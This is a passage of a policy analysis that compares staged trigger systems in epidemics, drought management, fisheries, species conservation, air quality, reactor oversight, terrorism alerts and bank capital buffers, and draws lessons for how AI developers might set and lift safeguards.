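In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) computed the best thresholds for changing alert stages in the Austin, Texas, area, which has about 2.2 million people. The city had four stages: blue (the least strict), yellow, orange and red (a stay-at-home order). The indicator was the seven-day average of new daily Covid-19 hospital admissions. The same threshold applied to entering and leaving a stage, and a two-week minimum in each stage prevented rapid switching.

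The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to each day in blue, 10 in yellow, 100 in orange and 1,000 in red. They searched for the thresholds with the lowest expected penalty among those that kept intensive-care patients within the 331 available beds in at least 95 percent of 300 simulated years. The resulting thresholds for yellow, orange and red were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. They then compared this policy with four others on 300 new simulations.

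| Policy | Line for red | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, yellow and red only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | 60% of intensive-care beds occupied by Covid-19 patients | 39 | 38% |
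| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did worse than the optimised ones on both counts, so the difference was not a trade-off between caution and cost. This was probably because they relied on bed occupancy, which rises some time after admissions do. The lockdown then starts late and has a larger outbreak to bring down.

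Dropping the orange stage raised the median time in red from 14 days to 65. But the four-stage policy reduced time in red by spending much of the winter in orange, where 85 percent of the simulated runs were on 1 January. How worthwhile that trade is depends on the tenfold steps in cost between stages, which the researchers chose. The 14-day median also equals the minimum stay in red. Yang and colleagues explain that when admissions briefly crossed the red threshold, the city often returned to orange as soon as the two weeks were up.

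Austin had used a system built this way since May 2020, so its record gives a partial check. In October 2020, the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, and the researchers found that the thresholds for the orange and red stages should be lower. The city did not announce the change until admissions began to rise, because it feared that an immediate announcement would undermine public trust. It entered red on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. The city returned to orange on 9 February and to yellow on 13 March, without going back to a stricter stage in between.

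Red therefore lasted 48 days, whereas the original simulations had projected 0 to 16 days with 90 percent probability. The forecast failed largely because it used the wrong bed count. The trigger still worked because the team checked its assumptions every week and corrected the thresholds in time, the only change it found reason to make. By March 2021, Austin's county had recorded fewer than half as many deaths per head as Texas as a whole, though the county and the state differ in many ways besides their triggers.

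### Entering and leaving a drought stage

Drought officials have to combine readings of rain, rivers and reservoirs that often disagree. Steinemann and Cavalcanti (2006), in *Developing multiple indicators and triggers for drought plans*, complained that planners often choose indicators and triggers arbitrarily, and that the indicators aren't statistically comparable. They applied their methods to the first drought plan for the US state of Georgia. The plan puts every indicator on a common scale based on how rare the reading is. A reading expected less than once in three years counts as level 1, and one expected less than once in twenty years counts as level 4.

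Under the plan, officials considered a declaration after two consecutive months at a given level on any one indicator, but conditions had to stay better for four months before the level came down. *A Real Test for the Georgia Drought Management Plan* (Zeng and Kim, 2011) lists monthly levels for north-central Georgia from January 2006 to October 2010, so other rules can be replayed on the same 58 months. The table shows how often a simple drought status would have switched on or off if any level above zero counted as drought.

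| Months needed to enter / leave | Three-month rainfall index | Flow of the Etowah River | More than half of ten indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 / 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 / 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 / 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Requiring two months of confirmation to enter or leave drought status delayed every change by a month and prevented none. The rainfall index covers three months, so consecutive readings share two-thirds of their data, and a low river tends to stay low. A second reading therefore adds little, as with the correlated errors in the mathematical models. All the added stability came from requiring four months to exit. On the river indicator, this two-in, four-out rule kept drought status on for 46 months instead of 39. The published levels may already include some smoothing, in which case a confirmation rule would do better on raw data.

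How officials combine the indicators matters as much as how long they wait. When more than half of the ten indicators had to agree, there were six changes under every rule. Requiring only one indicator would have classified the region as in drought for 55 of the 58 months, so Georgia's plan used a single indicator to start a discussion and left the declaration to officials.

Those officials were steadier than the rules in the table. They declared a level 1 response in June 2006 and kept it through the following winter, when at least half of the region's indicators had returned to normal. A mechanical two-in, four-out rule on the river would have lifted it in February 2007 and restored it in April. Instead, the state moved to level 2 in April and in September to level 4, which banned outdoor watering at homes. Ending the response was harder. Zeng and Kim, who worked for the state agency that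 ran the system, call the four-month rule prudent but say it made the indicators slow to respond to better conditions. The state declared the drought over in June 2009, and in July the Etowah was back at drought level. Georgia has since changed how often it reviews the indicators, depending on conditions. According to the Georgia Environmental Protection Division's *Drought Management*, officials report on them at least twice a year, and as often as monthly after two months of severe drought.

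An official drought level can stay steady while conditions are worse than it indicates, as happened in neighbouring South Carolina. In *Strategies for Mitigating Drought*, Mizzell, Carbone and Caldwell used several indicators to classify every month from 1949 to 2004 for one water supplier. The state's rainfall and drought indices showed some level of drought in 43 to 49 percent of months, but the supplier's reservoir showed it in only 10 percent. The indicators agreed much more closely on severe or extreme drought, which they showed in 6 to 9 percent of months. In the record drought of 1998 to 2002, the official declaration followed none of the triggers. It stayed at "moderate" from May 2000 through May 2002, although several indicators showed a more severe drought.

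### Limits on changes in fishing quotas

European managers set a total allowable catch for each fish stock every year, based on advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES). Fishing companies find it hard to plan when this figure changes sharply from year to year, so the European Commission asked scientists what would happen if it capped the yearly change. *An evaluation of multi-annual management strategies for ICES roundfish stocks* (Kell, Pilling and colleagues, 2006) simulated caps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent on eight stocks, running each case 100 times over 30 years. If scientists recommend a catch A, last year's catch was C and the cap is b, the new catch is A if A lies between (1 − b)C and (1 + b)C. Otherwise it is the nearer of those two limits.

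For the two hake stocks, the cap rarely mattered because recommended catches changed little anyway. For North Sea saithe, a 10 percent cap eventually led to the stock's collapse. Catches began low, and the cap kept them low while the stock grew, so for some years it seemed to protect the fish. But catches kept rising, and when several poor years for young fish shrank the stock, the cap prevented managers from cutting the catch fast enough. Caps of 20 percent or more did not cause a collapse. A much shorter simulation might not have shown the problem.

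With a 10 percent cap on yearly changes, halving a catch takes seven years. It takes four years with a 20 percent cap and two with a 40 percent cap. These delays add to the existing one, since collecting data, assessing the stock and setting the catch already takes up to five years to respond to a change in the population. For some stocks, the tighter caps replaced small yearly changes with larger swings over longer periods, so fishing companies got more warning of each change but eventually had to adapt to a bigger one.

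The simulated North Sea cod stock collapsed with or without a cap. Its long-run chance of staying above the danger level fell to 20 percent in every case, and the caps only postponed the decline. The target fishing rate was too high for the stock, and limiting how fast catches approach a target can't correct that. North Sea haddock numbers occasionally surge, and capped catches rose too slowly to make use of the extra fish.

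Kell and colleagues concluded that a depleted stock may need an asymmetric cap, which lets managers cut catches quickly but raise them only slowly. They hadn't tested one and said it should be tested before anyone recommended it. Later work considered the stability limit and the trigger together. ICES (2019) searched for the combination of fishing rate and trigger level that gave the largest catch with less than a 5 percent chance of the stock falling below its danger level. For cod, the best trigger level ranged from 130,000 to 190,000 tonnes of spawning fish, depending on the rest of the strategy, including its stability limits.

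### Flips, delay and harm

The triggers flip for different reasons in the three fields. In the Imperial simulation, the trigger causes its own flips because distancing brings cases down, which ends the distancing, and cases rise again. Georgia's drought indicators mostly followed the weather, which watering bans don't affect. In fisheries, quota caps suppress yearly changes but lead to slower and sometimes larger ones.

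A delay does more harm when the danger grows quickly. Early in the Covid-19 epidemic, cases doubled about every five days, so a lag of two to three weeks allowed them to grow sevenfold to eighteenfold. In 2007, a group of federal reservoirs serving Georgia fell from 1.4 million acre-feet to about 500,000 in eight months, losing about 8 percent of the original volume each month. Officials can therefore take a month to confirm a drought, but hospitals could fill if they took that long to confirm an outbreak. Saithe stocks decline more slowly than reservoirs drain or epidemics spread, but the capped response was slower than the stocks' decline.

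Two features of these cases, noisy indicators and delayed effects, carry over fairly directly to AI. Consecutive tests of a model can share errors, much as consecutive readings of the rainfall index share months of rain. A developer that waits for a second test may therefore act later without making steadier decisions, as Georgia would have. Because safeguards take effect with a delay, the saithe result is a warning against any rule that restricts how quickly they can tighten, such as a limit of one level per review.

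The epidemic finding that a wide gap between the entry and exit lines adds no time under restrictions does not apply to AI, because it depends on distancing driving the case count down to the exit line. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions doesn't make the underlying model worse at biology, so its test score stays the same and a low exit line may keep the filter on indefinitely. A pause in training is a partial exception, because it slows the growth of the ability being measured.

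AI developers also lack a good operating model. By March 2020, epidemiologists had a model of transmission from years of influenza planning and could narrow R0 to between 2.0 and 2.6. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI abilities grow or how they turn into harm, and forecasts of their growth have reversed twice in two years. Austin's researchers could correct their assumptions every week with daily hospital data, while a developer may get a handful of readings on an AI model before replacing it. A developer also can't always undo its mistakes the way a city can reopen restaurants or a state can lift a watering ban.

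Officials in these simulations also follow the rule. Ferguson and colleagues assumed fixed levels of public compliance, and Kell and colleagues assumed that fishing fleets reported their catches honestly. Real catches had mostly varied by only about 10 percent a year, even though the official procedure didn't cap yearly changes. Kell and colleagues suggest that institutional factors may have outweighed the scientific advice. None of these simulations includes a decision-maker who changes the threshold when it is about to take effect, so they can't show whether a trigger would survive the pressures described in the models of commitment.

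Developers can still use the method on a smaller scale. They could replay their own past test results under several candidate rules, as with the Georgia record, and then test the rules on hypothetical futures in which abilities grow slowly, quickly or in jumps. So little is known about which future is likely that a rule's average result would be misleading. It would be safer to look for the futures in which each rule fails badly, and to discard any rule that lets a model pass the danger level long before its safeguards are ready.

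## Regulatory records: slow exit in conservation, air quality, nuclear safety and terrorism alerts

Unlike simulated officials, who always follow the rule, real officials face lawsuits, lobbying and changes of government, and sometimes they rewrite the rule. Three long-running systems make a protective status easier to enter than to leave: the international Red List of threatened species, the US Clean Air Act and US oversight of nuclear reactors. Bank capital buffers, by contrast, rise slowly and fall quickly. The threat level on the US colour scale for terrorism also became hard to lower, though nobody had planned it that way, and in 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts that expire.

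### Threatened species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which sorts species by extinction risk. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, 2026) reports that assessors have covered 172,620 species and classed 48,646 as threatened. A species qualifies for a threatened category by meeting any one of that category's numerical criteria. For example, a species with fewer than 250 mature individuals is endangered, and one with fewer than 50 is critically endangered.

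Under the IUCN (2024) guidelines, assessors move a species to a higher category as soon as it meets a criterion for that category. They move it to a lower category only when it has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years. If the original classification was a mistake, they correct it immediately.

The five years start in the year when, according to the data, the species stopped meeting the criteria, whatever the date of the last review. COSEWIC's *Guidelines on transferring between status categories during a reassessment*, which adapts the rule for Canada, adds that if nobody can identify that year, the five years start in the current assessment year. A species with good annual counts may therefore move down at its next review, while an unmonitored species must wait another five years. A similar rule for AI would reward developers that test their models regularly.

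The wait guards against normal fluctuations in animal numbers. Suppose a species sits exactly at a threshold and has an even chance each year of landing on either side. If the years were independent, the species would take 62 years on average to have five good years in a row. Good years tend to cluster, so the real wait would be shorter, but a brief recovery still wouldn't be enough.

Moving a species to a lower-risk category can also reduce the protection that made its recovery possible. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) describes the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that assessors moved from endangered to lower risk in 1996. Its population fell by 90 percent soon afterwards, and in 2008 they classed it as critically endangered. After more conservation work, it reached near threatened in 2024. The study suggests that the earlier conservation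 work ended too soon. The order of events can't prove this, since the population might have crashed anyway. Waiting longer to reclassify the woylie might not have helped either, because the rule relies on past counts and the crash came later.

The woylie returned to a higher threat category twelve years after leaving one, although the rule allows no delay in moving a species up. Even under this rule, a species can't move up until an assessment shows that it qualifies.

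Assessors also have to record why a category changed. BGCI's *GTA Reassessment Guidelines* (2026), written for tree assessors, separates genuine changes, in which the species' situation improved or worsened, from non-genuine ones. The reasons for a non-genuine change are new information, a misreading of the criteria, incorrect data, a change in how biologists classify the species, a revision of the criteria, and "other". Finland's Red List uses similar codes, and Laji.fi's *Reasons for change* explains that only genuine changes support conclusions about how species are faring.

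About 1,500 species changed status between 2007 and 2024, according to Mongabay, on a list of 163,040. This total shows a trend in nature only after excluding the non-genuine changes. If botanists discover new stands of a hundred rare tree species, all hundred may move to a lower-risk category even though no forest has recovered.

AI developers could use almost the same codes to record whether the model, the measurement or the rule had changed. The minimum stay would apply when the model had changed, but the developer could correct a faulty measurement at once. Developers would therefore have a motive, which botanists rarely have, to record an inconvenient result as a measurement error and avoid the wait, so someone outside the company should confirm the code.

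The five-year rule has been part of the Red List's criteria for about three decades. Nobody has seen how the same species would have done under a rule of three years or ten, so the rule's long use doesn't show that five years is the right length.

### Air quality

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common pollutants and classes each area as meeting them (attainment) or not (nonattainment). For ozone, officials average each year's fourth-highest daily reading over three years, and the limit since 2015 has been 70 parts per billion. After setting a new limit, the EPA puts an area in nonattainment if its average is too high or if it contributes to a violation nearby, and the state must then adopt extra controls. The EPA can move an area into nonattainment later if its air gets worse.

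Averaging slows both entry and exit, and the delay depends on how far the readings are from the limit. Suppose an area's yearly figure jumps from 60 to 75 and stays there. The three-year averages are 65, 70 and 75, so the area exceeds the limit only in the third year. If the figure then drops back to 60, the next average is 70, so the area meets the limit after one year at the lower figure. In this example, averaging alone would make exit faster than entry.

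The Clean Air Act slows exit by adding conditions. Before the EPA can move an area to attainment, the area's average must meet the limit, the EPA must have fully approved the state's plan for cleaning up the air, and the state must have met the other requirements for nonattainment areas. The improvement must also come from permanent and enforceable cuts in emissions, so gains caused by a recession or a run of cool summers don't count.

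The last condition is a plan for keeping the air clean. The act, as published in GovInfo's *Maintenance plans*, requires the plan to cover at least ten years after the change of status. Eight years into that period, the state has to submit a second plan for the ten years after the first one ends. Each plan includes measures the state will take promptly if the area violates the limit again. The commitment therefore runs for twenty years, but the area loses its nonattainment label at the start.

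These conditions can keep an area in nonattainment after its air has met the limit. Some delay is normal, because the EPA has up to 18 months to rule on a complete request. The Cincinnati area met the limit for fine particles largely thanks to regional emissions trading, according to a federal appeals court opinion reprinted in *Ohio v. Sierra Club*. The EPA moved it to attainment even though the three states involved had never adopted the "reasonably available control measures" that the act prescribes for nonattainment areas. The area had apparently not needed those measures to meet the limit, but the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and the court ruled that the states had to adopt them before the EPA could move the area to attainment.

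Whether this would keep Cincinnati in the category too long depends on why its air improved. Trading programmes can end, and local controls would then protect the area from a relapse. If the trading had been permanent, the extra controls would have added cost for little benefit. The same question arises for an AI model that passes a test only because its host blocks certain requests. The developer should be able to lift other safeguards based on that result only if the host must keep the block in place.

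One lawsuit can't show how often slow exit goes too far. Counting changes in official status is also a poor way to measure whether slow exit protects people, because it would miss some relapses. When a former nonattainment area violates the limit again, the state first applies the measures in its maintenance plan, and the EPA may never change the area's status. Air readings from the years after each exit would be better evidence, especially if researchers could compare areas that adopted strong local controls with areas that relied on regional programmes.

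AI developers could borrow the maintenance plan more easily than the other conditions. A developer that lifts a safeguard could publish what it will keep monitoring, what reading would bring the safeguard back, and how many days restoring it would take. Such a plan would have addressed the woylie's problem more directly than a longer wait.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades problems at power plants as Green (very low safety significance), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). The grades apply to inspectors' findings and to performance indicators, which are statistics that plants report each quarter. Together, the grades determine which of five columns each plant is placed in. Plants in Column 1 get the ordinary inspections, those in Columns 2 to 4 get steadily more scrutiny, and those in Column 5 may not operate.

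Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a significant finding (anything worse than Green) counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors identified it. It stops counting when the plant has met every objective of a supplemental inspection, which examines the cause of the problem and the repair. If an indicator returns to Green before then, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the old colour so that the problem still counts.

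Backdating stops a plant from benefiting from slow paperwork. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant closes a Yellow finding in the middle of the first quarter. In March, inspectors identify another problem, which the NRC grades Yellow near the end of the second quarter. The new finding counts from 1 January, when the old one was still open, so the two Yellow findings overlap and the plant moves to Column 4.

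The exit rule used to include a fixed minimum stay. The NRC removed that minimum in May 2023, and in May 2026 it loosened the entry rule.

| | Before May 2023 | May 2023 to May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a significant finding counts | At least four full quarters | Until the plant passes the inspection | Until the plant passes the inspection |
| A bad indicator that returns to Green | Stops adding to the plant's total | Counts until the plant passes the inspection | Counts until the plant passes the inspection |
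| Three White inputs in one performance area | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| A White finding that the plant's owner identified | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count, though inspectors still follow it up |

The dispute over the minimum stay began when the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to close White findings as soon as inspectors had followed them up. In June 2019 the NRC's staff proposed ending the four-quarter minimum but counting a bad indicator until the plant passed an inspection, because the indicator could return to Green without anyone fixing the cause. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Staff Recommends Scaling Back Reactor Inspections*, the staff admitted that the first change could look like "a relaxation of regulatory oversight". They judged the two changes together to be neutral, and argued that plants would have a reason to fix problems and ask for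 inspection sooner.

Jeff Baran, then one of the NRC's commissioners, had already objected to quick closure in a March 2019 speech printed in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). His example was the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, which reached Column 4 on three White findings and no Yellow or Red ones. Because of the White findings, inspectors looked more closely and found major problems. Baran said that under all the changes then under discussion, Pilgrim would not even have reached Column 2.

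His argument shows that the minimum stay also affected entry into the higher columns. Suppose a plant receives three White findings five months apart. If each counts for at least a year, all three overlap for two months. If each instead ends when the plant passes its inspection, and the plant passes within four months each time, no two overlap. Shortening the stay would then keep the plant out of Column 3, even though Column 3 still required the same number of findings.

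The staff withdrew the 2019 package in August 2021 and planned a separate paper on the minimum stay, according to a later NRC status report. The Commission accepted the trade in 2023 (Merzke, 2023, *ROP Enhancement Changes to Assessment Program*). The trade was sensible in itself, because a plant that has fixed its problem no longer has to wait out the minimum stay, and one lucky quarter no longer improves a plant's total.

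The next amendment was more contentious. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, proposed that a plant should no longer move to Column 3 for accumulating White findings, however many it had. A law and an executive order had required the NRC to make oversight more efficient. The staff had reviewed 84 significant findings from 2015 to 2024 and noted that no plant had moved to Column 3 this way since 2015. They conceded that the change might leave a plant with persistent problems in Column 2 too long, but said the NRC could depart from the rule in such a case.

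Two commissioners voted against this part. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell drew the opposite conclusion from the same record, writing that the programme "may be working as intended". If plants knew that a third White finding would bring a much larger inspection, they had a reason to avoid one. In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Marzano called the change premature. White findings that owners had identified themselves would no longer count against them, so there might be far fewer findings, and the old threshold might then work well. The Commission approved the change in January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), and it took effect in May.

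The decade without a case is weaker evidence than either side implied, because most of it came after the rule had become harder to trigger. In December 2015 the Commission raised the number of White inputs in one area that put a plant in Column 3 from two to three. Pilgrim's final White finding came in September 2015, just before that change, but it moved the plant to Column 4 and so does not count as a move to Column 3. A trigger that never fires may be deterring bad performance, may be set too high or may have become unnecessary. Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as what inspectors find when they look closely at plants just below the threshold.

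The NRC has some evidence of that kind from a related programme, which looks for causes, such as human error, that recur across minor findings. Under the original criteria, a "theme" existed when four findings in a year shared a cause. Gavrilas reports that plants would have reached that level 89 times since 2015, and about half of those themes would have lasted only one assessment period. The NRC had since raised the number of findings required for a theme. It declared a formal issue only when a theme persisted for three periods in a row, and it declared two such issues.

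An NRC review found that plants with themes were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within a year. This suggests that some of the readings the confirmation rule discarded were real warnings rather than noise, though it doesn't prove that acting on a first theme would have helped.

Plants still leave Column 4 slowly. The NRC expects real improvement to take longer than several quarters. After a plant leaves, regional offices can keep some of the extra oversight for up to two years, including up to 200 hours of inspection. The Pilgrim plant spent three and a half years in the column, from September 2015 to March 2019, according to NRC's *Pilgrim, Column 4 Activities, Inspections, and Other Milestones* (2019). Its owner closed it permanently less than three months later, so nobody could observe whether the improvement lasted.

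Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and five in the second. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announces a 38 percent cut in routine inspection hours, citing better performance across the industry. Fewer inspection hours may produce fewer findings whether or not the plants are safer, which will make the record harder to interpret. A developer that cut back its dangerous-capability tests after a series of good results would have the same difficulty.

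### Terrorism alerts

The United States introduced a five-colour scale of terrorism threats on 12 March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Green meant low risk, blue guarded, yellow elevated, orange high and red severe. The scale had no numerical thresholds for raising or lowering the level. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set the level after officials reviewed the intelligence and consulted the White House.

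DHS's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System* lists a starting level of yellow and 16 later changes. By the end of 2005 the department had raised the level to orange seven times, five nationwide and two for particular places or industries, and had lowered it again each time. The five national alerts lasted between 10 and 30 days. In August 2006 the department raised the level to red for the only time, for flights from Britain, and to orange for other flights. Three days later it lowered the level for flights from Britain to orange too.

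The Washington Times (2011) reported that the level then stayed at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else for nearly five years. DHS never used green or blue. The system went from changing often to not changing at all, without becoming more informative.

In 2009 a task force under Fran Townsend, a former homeland security adviser, and William Webster, a former director of the FBI and CIA, reviewed the scale. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes its finding of public indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence". Members disagreed about whether to drop the colours. If the government kept a scale, they wanted three levels and alerts for specific industries or places, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* had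 listed similar complaints, including vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost to states and businesses of each change.

The task force also explained why the level was hard to lower. An official who lowers it may be blamed for a later attack, whereas few people will blame one who leaves it alone. In extracts from its report published on Security Debrief, the task force wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways". It proposed returning the level to blue within 15 days unless credible intelligence supported keeping it higher. The extracts also call for written criteria for issuing alerts and staff to apply them, which suggests that the lack of a way to lower the level was not the only problem.

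The system that replaced the scale in 2011 had two kinds of alert, elevated and imminent. City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* explains that each alert has an end date, which the department can extend if new information arrives or the threat changes. Officials issued no national alert over the following year, although the authorities kept foiling plots. Zuckerman (2012), in *National Terrorism Threat Level*, notes that they instead warned the groups at risk, such as religious organisations. This may mean that targeted warnings worked better, or that the new alerts were too hard to issue.

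Expiry dates have not stopped warnings from becoming permanent. In 2015 DHS added a third form of warning, the bulletin, for general threats. In November 2017 it replaced a bulletin from that May with another six-month bulletin, which described a "continuing" threat and a "generational fight" against terrorism. When officials expect a threat to last a generation, a six-month limit does little more than require them to reissue the warning twice a year.

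### Slow exit compared with automatic expiry

Slow exit keeps a protective status in place until somebody shows that it is no longer needed, whereas automatic expiry ends it unless somebody shows that it is still needed.

Letting a safeguard expire makes sense when the danger fades if nothing happens. The first orange alert, in September 2002, concerned a possible plot timed for the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, and officials lowered it two weeks later. If there is a 40 percent chance that such a plot is real, and a real plot has an 80 percent chance of coming to light within 15 days, then 15 quiet days lower the chance that it exists to about 12 percent. A dangerous ability in an AI model, however, remains even if no one visibly uses it. If there is a 40 percent chance that the ability exists, and a real one has only a 10 percent chance of coming to light in a year, a quiet year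 lowers the estimate to just under 38 percent, which is little reason to let a safeguard lapse.

The two rules also give developers different incentives to test. When slow exit requires an inspection, as it has at US reactors since 2023, a company benefits from gathering evidence and inviting scrutiny because the restriction won't end otherwise. Under expiry, a company that dislikes a restriction can benefit from gathering no evidence before the end date. This matters more for AI than for terrorism, because intelligence agencies investigate plots themselves, while AI developers run or control access to most tests of their own models.

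An expiry date is most justified when keeping a status is very expensive and nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it, as can happen with a pause in training. In the earlier worked example of fast entry and slow exit, one mistaken reading could have kept a pause in force indefinitely. An end date would prevent this, but it can also come too soon. In Imperial College's epidemic simulation, a fixed three-month package of measures ended before the danger peaked. Renewal therefore has to be quick when the evidence still supports it.

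A developer could use a different default for each action. A filter on dangerous biology questions would stay on until the model passed a new test by an outside team. A pause would end after, say, 90 days unless an independent body renewed it on evidence from that period. If the developer had not given that body the access it needed, the pause would be extended automatically, so the developer would gain nothing by withholding evidence. Requiring recent evidence would also make it harder for renewal to become as routine as it did for the terrorism bulletins. No regulator in these four fields has tried this combination, so the length of the term and the standard for renewal would need testing, perhaps first on replayed records like Georgia's.

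## Financial records: bank buffers, interest-rate thresholds and trading halts

Financial authorities have much better data than AI developers. They measure credit every quarter, unemployment every month and share prices every second. Even so, a trigger for bank capital left many countries with too little of it when the pandemic began, two central banks replaced their unemployment thresholds early, and, after four days, China suspended a rule for halting share trading. Wrong forecasts and estimates caused much of the trouble in banking and monetary policy. In China, investors could tell that a halt was near, which gave them a reason to sell first.

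### How the bank buffer works

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, added a capital buffer that varies with the credit cycle. *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) asks authorities to make banks build up the buffer while credit is growing too fast, and to release it when the financial system is under stress so that banks can absorb losses without cutting back on lending.

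The suggested size depends on the credit-to-GDP gap. An authority divides total private borrowing by GDP and subtracts the long-run trend of that ratio. If the gap is G percentage points, the guide gives the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily:

- 0 if G is 2 or less
- 2.5 × (G − 2)/8 if G is between 2 and 10
- 2.5 if G is 10 or more

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 percent, or £1.25 billion for a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Because the buffer rises gradually, a one-point error in the gap changes the buffer by at most about 0.3 percentage points. With a single threshold, the same error could switch the whole requirement on or off.

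Authorities announce increases in the bank buffer up to 12 months ahead, but cuts take effect at once. Release is immediate, unlike the slow exit for reactors and threatened species, because banks are supposed to use up the buffer in a crisis. If they had to keep it, they might stop lending just when businesses needed loans. A filter on an AI model isn't used up when it blocks an attack, so this argument for quick release doesn't apply to it.

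The committee tells authorities not to follow the guide mechanically, partly because the gap can grow when GDP falls. Suppose private borrowing is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 148 percent. The gap is 2 points, so the guide sets no buffer. If GDP then falls 5 percent while borrowing and the trend stay the same, the ratio rises to about 158 percent and the gap to almost 10 points. The guide would then set nearly the maximum buffer during a recession.

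The credit gap was the best indicator for building the buffer because it tended to rise well before past crises, but it was not the best for releasing it, since credit can keep growing after banks are already under stress. The committee therefore suggests watching banks' results and market signs of stress when deciding on a release. Ordinary hysteresis, which sets entry and exit thresholds on the same indicator, could have led to the buffer being released too late.

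### Errors that take years to appear

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the gaps that US officials would have calculated at the time with gaps calculated from data through 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. For most of the methods they tried, the early and final gaps had opposite signs 25 to 40 percent of the time.

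This came mainly from changes in the estimated trend, and little of it from corrections to the credit or GDP figures. A statistician estimating the trend in 1995 can use data from before and after that year, but for the latest quarter only earlier data exist. Three years of fast credit growth may be a temporary boom or the start of a new long-run trend, and only later data can show which. Anyone estimating how fast AI abilities are growing has the same difficulty with the latest few models.

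Edge and Meisenzahl supposed that officials would require a buffer whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its historical range. When the real-time gap was that high, the final gap was also that high at most 40 percent of the time, and with some methods almost never. Under several methods, officials would have required a buffer between 2001 and 2003 that the final figures did not support. That buffer would have left US banks up to $67.3 billion short of capital in mid-2003. Earlier research by Edge and a colleague found that each missing dollar of capital cuts lending by $1.86, so a shortfall of $67.3 billion would cut lending by about $125 billion. But that rate comes from capital shortfalls in general, so the effect of a new requirement might be different.

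A confirmation rule would have done little to prevent these false alarms. For most methods, including the Basel Committee's, only a modest part of the revision came within the first year, so four quarterly readings in a row could all have contained the same error.

Other researchers defend the credit-to-GDP gap. Giese finds that it gave good advance warning of past UK crises and that Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism doesn't seem important for the UK. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics, accepts many of their points but concludes that the gap has been a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

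Both sides can be right, because a reading can differ from its final value and still warn of a crisis. The US alarm of 2003 looks false against the final gap, but a banking crisis began four years later. The boom in between probably raised the final estimate of the trend, making borrowing in 2003 look more normal than it had at the time. The number of false alarms therefore depends on whether one judges them by the revised indicator or by whether a banking crisis followed.

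### March 2020 and the standing buffer

The pandemic tested buffers differently, because no measure of credit could have predicted it. Authorities in several countries lowered their buffers within weeks, according to Bank Underground's *With a little help from my friends* (2020). The UK cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero on 11 March. Authorities can only release buffers that banks have already built, and Mack (2021) writes that most EU countries had built up too little before the pandemic. Mack adds that banks were unwilling or unable to use the buffers they had.

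Banks are more likely to use released capital if they know how long the release will last, because a bank that expects the requirement to return in three months has a reason to hold on to the money. The Basel Committee had advised authorities to give an expected duration, and some did. LexBlog's *BoE record of the Financial Policy Committee June 2020* (2020) reports that the UK expected to keep its buffer rate at zero until at least March 2021, unless the outlook changed materially. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council (2020) did not expect to recommend an increase before 2021. These statements in effect set a minimum period for the release, although neither was binding.

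Since then, more countries have chosen to keep a buffer in normal times. The Basel Committee (2024) calls this a positive neutral buffer because it applies when risks are "neither subdued nor elevated". The UK's rate reached its normal level of 2 percent in July 2023. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020) describes how Australia's regulator had been considering a default buffer even before the pandemic. The regulator introduced one of 1 percent in 2023. MLex's *Countercyclical capital buffers are useful tool for stability, Basel Committee says* (2024) reports that authorities with such a buffer found it helpful in various crises, including Covid. These authorities are partly judging their own policy, but the basic advantage is hard to dispute, because banks already hold the capital when a shock arrives, whether or not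 anyone predicted it.

Regulators still have to decide how large a standing buffer should be, and banks bear its cost even in quiet years. The AI equivalent would be a basic set of safeguards on every frontier model, whatever its test scores, with triggers controlling only additional safeguards. If a test missed a dangerous ability, the model would still have partial protection. Because the basic set would also cover harmless models, it should consist of measures that place little burden on legitimate users, such as protecting the model's weights from theft and monitoring for misuse, and could not include a pause.

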